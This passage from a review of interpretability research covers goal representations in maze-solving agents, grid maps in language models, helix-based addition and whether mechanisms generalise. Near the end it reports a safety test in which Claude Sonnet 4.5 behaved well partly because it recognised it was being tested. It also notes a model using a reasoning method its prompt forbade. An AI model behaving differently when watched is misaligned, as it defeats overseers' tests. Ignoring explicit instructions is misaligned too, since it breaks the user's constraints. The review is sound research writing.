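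A statistical model using three distances predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when the cheese was far from the top-right corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from that square in a straight line. The distance to the corner mattered most, since removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

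The straight-line effect is surprising, because only the number of steps should matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that visual closeness to the cheese triggers pursuit. But when they compared 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the straight-line effect was absent in three and slightly reversed in a fourth, while the effects of the other two distances had the same direction in all 13.

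### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues plotted these channels for mazes with cheese in different places and picked out 11 in which a patch of positive activity moved with the cheese.

If these channels only carry the cheese's position, copying their activations from another maze should have no effect as long as the cheese is in the same place. In a test on 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was elsewhere.

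A second test gave a less clear result. Move probabilities changed by an average of 0.88% across every open square in 30 mazes when the copied activations came from a maze with cheese in the same place, and by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere. Most of the change therefore had nothing to do with moving the cheese, so the channels must carry other information too. The researchers point out that averaging over all squares may also mask large changes at the few squares where a choice matters.

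### Redirecting the mouse

The simplest edit changes one of the 32,768 activations at this stage. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point on the channel's grid that corresponds to a chosen square, and the mouse often walked towards that square instead of the cheese. It did not always do so, just as it does not always go to real cheese.

To measure success, they took the direct path to the target and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its moves:

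score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The score makes near and distant targets comparable, but it is not the chance of reaching the target. For a target ten steps away, a score of 0.695 means a 2.6% chance that the mouse walks there without a wrong or wasted move, although it could still arrive after a detour.

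The score depends heavily on where the target is. *Cheese vector paper* (2023), a summary by the same researchers, plots the score against the target's distance from the route between the mouse's start and the top-right corner. The score falls from about 0.9 on that route to below 0.3 at 25 steps away. Some of the high scores would occur without any edit, because the mouse already tends to follow this route. Still, the edits raised the score at every distance compared with the unedited network, by up to five times for targets near the route.

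Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of these edits, so the network must also track cheese outside the 11 channels.

Mini and colleagues also edited the agent's activations by adding or subtracting vectors, each the difference between two sets of activations. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. To make a "top-right vector", they opened a path further into the top-right corner and recorded how the activations changed. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

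### Where the cheese is and how much it matters

A mouse that walks to an edited location might have a new goal, or it might have the same goal and wrong information about where the cheese is. The results for the cheese vector favour the second explanation. Subtracting the vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector controlled how strongly cheese attracts the mouse, its effect shouldn't depend on the cheese's position, and adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often, which it didn't.

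The top-right vector may be closer to a preference. Mini and colleagues suspect that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner and that the vector raises it. But this vector also comes from a change in the maze, so it may only signal that a path to the corner is open.

The edits therefore show how the network receives information about one of its goals, but not why it goes to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another. Taufeeque and colleagues got further on this question in Sokoban, where they traced the competition between path channels to particular weights.

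*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looked for that choice in the last convolutional layer of the cheese network, where several channels signal a direction. When channel 73 is highly active, the mouse nearly always goes right. In mazes like those in training, going right then leads to the cheese. In mazes with cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went right at 98% of decision squares where the channel was highly active. Going right at these squares led to the cheese only about a third of the time and to the corner the rest of the time.

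The post proposes that the final layers add up many such signals and that the mouse follows the strongest total. It tests this by switching off channel 121, which signals "up", in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before the edit. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. It does not show that the channel contains the goal of reaching the corner, because the mouse rarely needs to go up in these mazes and the same edit could make it do worse in others. A more direct test would be to add up the signals from all the channels and check whether the total predicts the mouse's choice.

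### A transformer with an adjustable target

Researchers can change a decision transformer's aim through its input, without editing any activations. The model learns from recorded games, and its input includes the reward still to be earned. It should imitate successful games when that reward is set high and failed games when it is set low.

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom and Colognese (2023) trained a small decision transformer on a MiniGrid task in which an agent has to reach a green square while obstacles move at random. Walking into an obstacle or a wall ends the game with a reward of −1. When given a target reward of 0.9, the transformer goes to the green square. With a target of 0, it avoids both the square and the obstacles until time runs out. With a target of −1, it stays away from the green square and hits an obstacle.

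The transformer has one layer with two attention heads, and its authors removed the usual normalisation steps. Its preference for moving forward over turning right is therefore a sum of contributions from its parts. One contribution comes straight from the embedding of the square ahead, which the input describes with a number for the type of object and another for its colour:

contribution = 0.27 × object number − 0.742 × colour number

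| Square ahead | Object | Colour | Contribution to "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Green square | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This keeps the agent out of walls, but avoiding obstacles depends on one of the attention heads. When the square ahead is empty, the head attends more to the target reward, which pushes the agent forward. When the square is occupied, the head attends to the view instead, and a high object number then lowers the score for moving forward. With this head ablated, the agent walked into obstacles even at a target reward of 0.9.

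More than one component keeps the agent out of the green square when the target is −1. Ablating the other head made the agent enter the square from above, and ablating the feed-forward layer made it enter from the left. An edit that seems to remove a goal in one situation may therefore leave it intact in another.

Bloom and Colognese call their results a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. They could not explain why the agent tends to move clockwise around the grid. The input format also distorts what the transformer learns. Obstacles are encoded as 6 and green squares as 8, so an obstacle looks like three quarters of a green square, and early versions avoided both. The green square was always in the corner and the same colour, so the transformer could have used either its position or its colour to find it. The cheese maze had the same ambiguity, but here nobody moved the green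 square to resolve it.

Later posts studied a three-layer decision transformer. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023) introduces the model on a task where the agent must remember an instruction, and *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023) reports extensive structure in the model's embeddings.

### Agents with several goals

The cheese network has channels that track one object. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a network in which the same channels respond to four objects, but at different strengths. The objects are a gem and the blue, green and red keys that the agent has to collect in that order to reach it. Even in a maze without locks, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time.

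Adding 4.8 to every activation in one late layer made the agent go to the green key first in 94% of tests. The best result for the red key in that layer was 52%, from subtracting 5.8, but adding 0.3 in an earlier layer made the agent go to the red key first in 75% of tests. In normal play, activations are strongly negative in areas the agent has not visited, and they rise towards zero as it collects the keys. Raising every activation may therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. The thesis has no firm explanation for why lowering them leads the agent to the red key.

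A more precise edit set the activity to zero in three arms of a cross-shaped maze, and the agent always went to the fourth. It avoided the edited arms whichever object they contained, so the edit controls where the agent goes, not which object it prefers. According to the thesis, adding a constant may redirect the agent through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

Some agents may have no goal representation to edit. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studied a transformer with about five million parameters, trained with reinforcement learning in Craftax, a two-dimensional world where an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Linear probes predicted the agent's next achievement well, but so did probes trained only on the agent's input. Steering with the probes' vectors did not redirect the agent.

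Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows only, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy. The researcher interprets this as evidence that the agent has separate reflexes for separate goals rather than a general planner that could accept any goal. This conclusion may be too strong, because the transplanted weights were trained on the new reward and may have added a behaviour that the original agent lacked.

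*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) comes closer to changing how an agent values places. Its agent has a vector for its goal and one for each place, and it heads for places whose vectors resemble the goal's, sometimes passing up a shorter path to the goal. When the researchers gave every place in one of four rooms the negative of the goal's vector, the agent avoided that room. The experiment is preliminary, and the cheese network has no explicit goal vector to use in this way.

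### Predicting goals from training

It may be easier to predict an agent's goals from its training than to find them in its activations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in 8×8 mazes. Some agents had one goal object throughout training, and others switched to a second halfway through. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, although its training mazes had never contained more than one object at a time.

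They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two scores determines the choice:

Pr(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training did not require them to be.

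Goals learned in the first stage often remained after the second, even when pursuing them no longer earned a reward. This fits a guess in the post about the cheese network that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then learned to go to the cheese without fully losing the earlier goal. But the cheese network had only one stage of training, so the comparison is loose.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from the training history alone, using a few variables that change during training. The model does not show where a network stores these preferences, but researchers can look for activations that correspond to its variables. If one variable represents the value of a shape, changing the corresponding activations should alter the agent's choices wherever that shape appears. No edit to the cheese channels has had this effect.

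Their agents generally followed shape more than colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines followed colour. The studies used different objects, image sizes and mazes, and any of these could explain why the results differ.

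## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

Most of the networks described so far learned one narrow task. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, and navigating grids is at most a tiny part of their training. Researchers can give a language model a grid task and test whether it builds a map of the grid, or they can look inside the model for a mechanism already found in a small network.

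### A language model as the agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model receives the whole grid as text, with one token per square. It writes out its reasoning, then moves up, down, left or right. The grids range from 7×7 to 15×15 and have six wall densities, from 0 (no obstacles) to 1 (a maze without loops). The researchers generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density, and ran the agent ten times on each grid.

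The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15×15 grids. Walls affected its accuracy more than grid size did. Accuracy was 100% on open grids and 66.6% in mazes without loops.

The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes keep the shortest route the same length, and none had a statistically significant effect on the agent's performance. The agent therefore has no strong general preference for one direction. But the test would miss inconsistencies that cancel out. For example, an agent could solve some grids only before rotation and the same number of others only after it.

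A useless object did affect the agent. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another test with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind this difference could be due to chance.

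The paper suggests that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also be responsible, because it explains at length how keys and doors work, even though these grids have no door. Researchers could test this by telling the agent that the key is worthless.

### Reading a map from the activations

To test whether the model represents the grid internally, the researchers recorded its activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained probes to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square was the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding (for squares outside a smaller grid). A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe reached only 39.1% on those grids, so the researchers conclude that the model represents the grid non-linearly.

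This conclusion does not follow, because a linear probe with these inputs could not read a map however the model stored it. For each possible answer, it calculates:

score = weights × activations + a·x + b·y + constant

The probe receives the same activations for every square of a grid, so the scores of two squares differ only because of their coordinates. If it scores (1,1) higher than (1,2) for "agent" in one grid, it must do so in every grid, wherever the agent is. Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoided this problem in their maze transformers by training a separate linear probe for each side of each cell. Separate probes for each square would show whether GPT-OSS-20B has a linear map too.

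The non-linear probe recovers a blurred map. It usually marks the correct squares for the agent and the goal, but it also marks some of their neighbours, and it often misses walls. Even on 15×15 grids, its top prediction for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two squares off on average. The probe can also get some squares right from their coordinates alone, without using the activations. In an 11×11 grid with a wall all the way around, 40 of the 121 squares are always wall.

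After the model had finished reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to read. A small transformer trained to decode the agent's plan predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Longer plans were slightly easier to read before reasoning than after, but even then the decoder got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because routes often continue straight ahead.

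The paper interprets these changes as a shift from the layout of the grid to the choice of a move. This is plausible, but it does not mean that the model has lost access to the layout. The full grid is still in the prompt, and the model can retrieve it through attention, so it has little need to keep a copy at the last tokens.

### Does the agent use the map?

The researchers calculated the best moves on the decoded map and found that 82.5% of the agent's moves were among them. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the agent sometimes acts sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings.

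However, the agent's moves matched the real grid even better, at about 87%. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was usually right on the real grid (86.6% of the time at 7×7 and 61.1% at 15×15). In those cases, the probe had probably decoded the map incorrectly. The agent's moves fitted better when the researchers accepted several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but some improvement was inevitable because more moves then count as correct.

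Activation patching is a more direct test. The researchers made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common, and copied activations from one run into the other. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the agent's move in 456 runs. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only when applied to the tokens that describe the grid or to the token just before the answer.

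The paper infers that the information is spread across layers, but the successful patches reveal little about where the map is or how the model uses it. Patching every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, and patching every layer just before the answer amounts to copying over the other run's decision.

The failures are also hard to interpret, because a patch at one layer doesn't remove information that other tokens copied from the grid in earlier layers. GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Barez and colleagues point out that a patch in such a model can change which blocks the later layers use.

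The evidence that a map affects behaviour is therefore much weaker for GPT-OSS-20B than for Stan and Terry, whose paths Spies and colleagues could often reroute by changing one feature after the first layer. GPT-OSS-20B may use a map in the same way, but nobody has yet found an edit that would show it.

### Why the researchers set fog aside

The researchers had also planned to run these tests on grids where fog hides the squares the agent has not yet seen, but GPT-OSS-20B did badly on them. It retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. More reasoning did not help, and neither did showing the model its earlier reasoning. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls.

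In their written reasoning, the models focused on the next step and rarely mentioned earlier ones. The researchers suspect that the models had not trained on similar problems. They set these grids aside because they could not tell whether a bad move came from a lack of ability or a failure to pursue the goal.

### How well do language models solve mazes?

Li and colleagues, whose comparison of maze formats is discussed above, tested four models from 2025 on mazes from 5×5 to 9×9. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

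| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, character map | 9×9, list | 9×9, character map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 | 34 | 42 | 14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 | 26 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 24 | 10 |

Instructions mattered as much as format. Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved none of the 5×5 lists when it wasn't asked to reason. Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust spatial world model, since a model with one should do about equally well in both formats. But the scores on character maps are suspiciously similar for models that differ so much on lists, so something about the maps or the scoring may have limited all four models' scores.

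Li and colleagues also asked each model several questions about distances in a maze and repeated the first question at the end. Gemini wrote out a full breadth-first search both times. They take this as a sign that models do not build up knowledge of the maze, although Claude often referred back to its earlier answer. But a model could have an internal map and still repeat the calculation, and the study did not look at activations.

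Newer models do much better on character maps. *From Pixels to BFS* gives models 100 mazes as images and asks for a shortest route. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 96 of them. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 from images but 90 when it received the same mazes as text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same low reasoning setting, solved 2 from images and 80 from text. The Claude models therefore had more trouble reading the picture than finding the route.

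Most of this success depends on written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 15 mazes, and eight of those were almost empty grids. In its visible reasoning, Claude copies the image into rows of characters, follows a route until it hits a wall, then goes back and tries another. When the prompt forbade this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it anyway. The paper argues that all the models work this way, though it had less direct evidence for those whose reasoning was hidden.

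Maze transformers such as Stan and Terry have to do any searching in their activations, whereas a language model can store intermediate results in its text, as Ma and Sojoudi's networks do. A single pass through the language model may therefore need to carry out only the next small step, so researchers looking for a complete search algorithm within one pass might not find it.

GPT-5.5 answered four of ten 20×20 mazes correctly. Three of these had no route, and the fourth had a route of 37 steps. *From Pixels to BFS* attributes the six failures to searches that exceeded the token limit, but only two of those answers ran out of tokens. Three others gave a route of the correct length that did not match a stored solution. The benchmark stores at most 50 shortest routes per maze, so some of those three answers could have been correct.

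These results are from April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that two of them solved Baba Is You, a grid puzzle in which the player pushes words around to change the rules. A year earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 could finish only the introductory level. The low score on 20×20 mazes is therefore not a good guide to what the best models can do now.

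### Addition on a helix

The best-known mechanism to reappear in language models is the "clock" algorithm for modular addition, in which a small transformer places numbers on circles and adds their angles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for it in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using ordinary addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

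"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the models it studied represent a number by its position on four circles and a line. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the period is how far one must count to go around the circle once. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the paper calls the whole shape a generalised helix. It describes each number with nine values: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each circle.

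In 37 + 48, the circle with period 10 represents the last digit. On this circle, 37 is at 252° and 48 is at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 133.2° and 172.8°, which add up to 306°, the position of 85. The line distinguishes 85 from 185, which share the same position on every circle because all four periods divide 100.

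To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum such as 12 + 48 and replaced the activations at the first number with the helix's description of another number, such as 37. This raised the score of the new correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the other number's real activations. A general compression method that, like the helix, used nine values reached 6.13. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely.

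They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the sums correctly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm. They have good evidence that the models start with helices for the two numbers and end with one for the sum, but much less evidence for how the models compute that sum. A model that represents every number on a helix would represent the answer that way too, even if it had looked the sum up in a memorised table. They suspect that the models multiply cosines and sines, as the clock requires, but they could not isolate this step. The fit was also weaker in Llama, the most accurate of the three.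 Nikankin and colleagues had earlier proposed that language models do arithmetic with many heuristics, each implemented by particular neurons.

The test that distinguished the clock algorithm from the "pizza" algorithm in small networks could help narrow this down. The pizza algorithm works with midpoints, so its score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers being added. If GPT-J's scores for correct answers also depended on that difference, rotation would be an unlikely explanation.

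### What would count as the same mechanism?

Results from toy networks may not generalise to language models, which differ in size, training data and the number of tasks their weights have to handle. Whether the results for addition carry over depends on which aspects of the mechanisms have to match. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond. The last column of the table below applies them to GPT-J and the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113.

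| Correspondence | Question | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do the parts do the same job? | Both networks turn circular codes for two numbers into an answer; whether GPT-J multiplies them is unknown |
| Developmental | Do they appear at a similar point in training? | Neither study compared this |
| Positional | Are they at a similar depth? | Hard to compare, as one network has a single layer and the other has 28 |
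| Relational | Do they interact with other parts in the same way? | In both, attention gathers the numbers at the last token and feed-forward layers help to combine them |
| Configurational | Do they have the same geometry? | Both have circles, but GPT-J's follow the decimal system and come with a line |

So the general method seems to carry over better than the details. The decimal periods make sense for a model trained on human text, but there was no similar reason for the small network's five frequencies.

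Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithms or patterns of computation, from strong universality, where their internal representations converge too. They find reasonable support for the weak version, but support for the strong version comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have found to be fragile. If only the weak version holds, even a complete explanation of one network might not apply to another.

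Trott expects that the operations most likely to recur are simple ones that directly help predict tokens. One example is a head that attends to the previous token, similar to the first-layer heads that collect connections in maze transformers. Trott looked for such heads in language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds for each of four sizes. The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly all of the models, but their positions varied considerably. They appeared earlier and attended more strongly in larger models, but larger models have more heads, so their strongest head would tend to score higher anyway. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

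### One task, several circuits

Even within one model, mechanisms can differ between variants of the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several variants of four simple tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of items. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, then checked whether it also worked on other variants of the same task. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

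In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the contents of one box. Researchers used questions about the first object in the list to find a circuit in Qwen. The circuit reproduced most of the model's behaviour on those questions, scoring 0.93 out of 1, but scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

The total of 43 depends heavily on this task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. In the other tasks, 15 of 35 pairs worked in both directions, including all nine for completing a repeated sequence. A one-way result does not always point to separate mechanisms, because one circuit may contain the other plus some extra parts.

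The study compares task variants within a model and gives no direct evidence about small networks. But if changing the position of an object can change the circuit, researchers have little reason to assume that a circuit from a toy network will cover all forms of the same task. Standard tests might not reveal the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with the box task, they obtained a single circuit that scored well on both, although the circuit for each separate task failed on the other task. Similarly, a circuit found using both short and long maze routes could combine two methods.

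### Why not start with the large model?

If researchers have to confirm every finding in a language model anyway, they could skip the small network. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a broader version of this argument, explaining why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and turned to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Nanda presents the same change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda also led the study of modular addition, which produced one of the best-known results on a toy network.

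The post's main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved badly in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. They could do this without knowing the model's whole algorithm. Studying a maze network could not have revealed the problem, because such a network has no concept of a test.

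*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also argues that researchers easily fool themselves without a practical task to measure progress. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and says this taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more by testing whether probes built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. The team now recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting and probing, and developing new ones only when those fail.

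The post does not say that complete reverse-engineering is useless or should stop, and there are good reasons to continue some of it. One commenter objects that nobody can predict the uses of a fundamental discovery, and that judging research by expected impact would have been a poor guide for Newton or Darwin. Barez and colleagues write that detailed methods such as circuit discovery can require more computing power than is practical for frontier models. They list toy models with known mechanisms among the ways to build better tests of such methods.

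Small networks can also supply ideas to test. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for an addition algorithm based on circles in large language models because Nanda and colleagues had found one in a one-layer transformer. However, researchers who expect such an algorithm may accept evidence that fits other algorithms equally well. Techniques can carry over even when mechanisms do not. Researchers suppressed Claude's awareness of being tested by subtracting a vector from its activations, much the same method Mini and colleagues had used to make a simulated mouse ignore the cheese in a maze.
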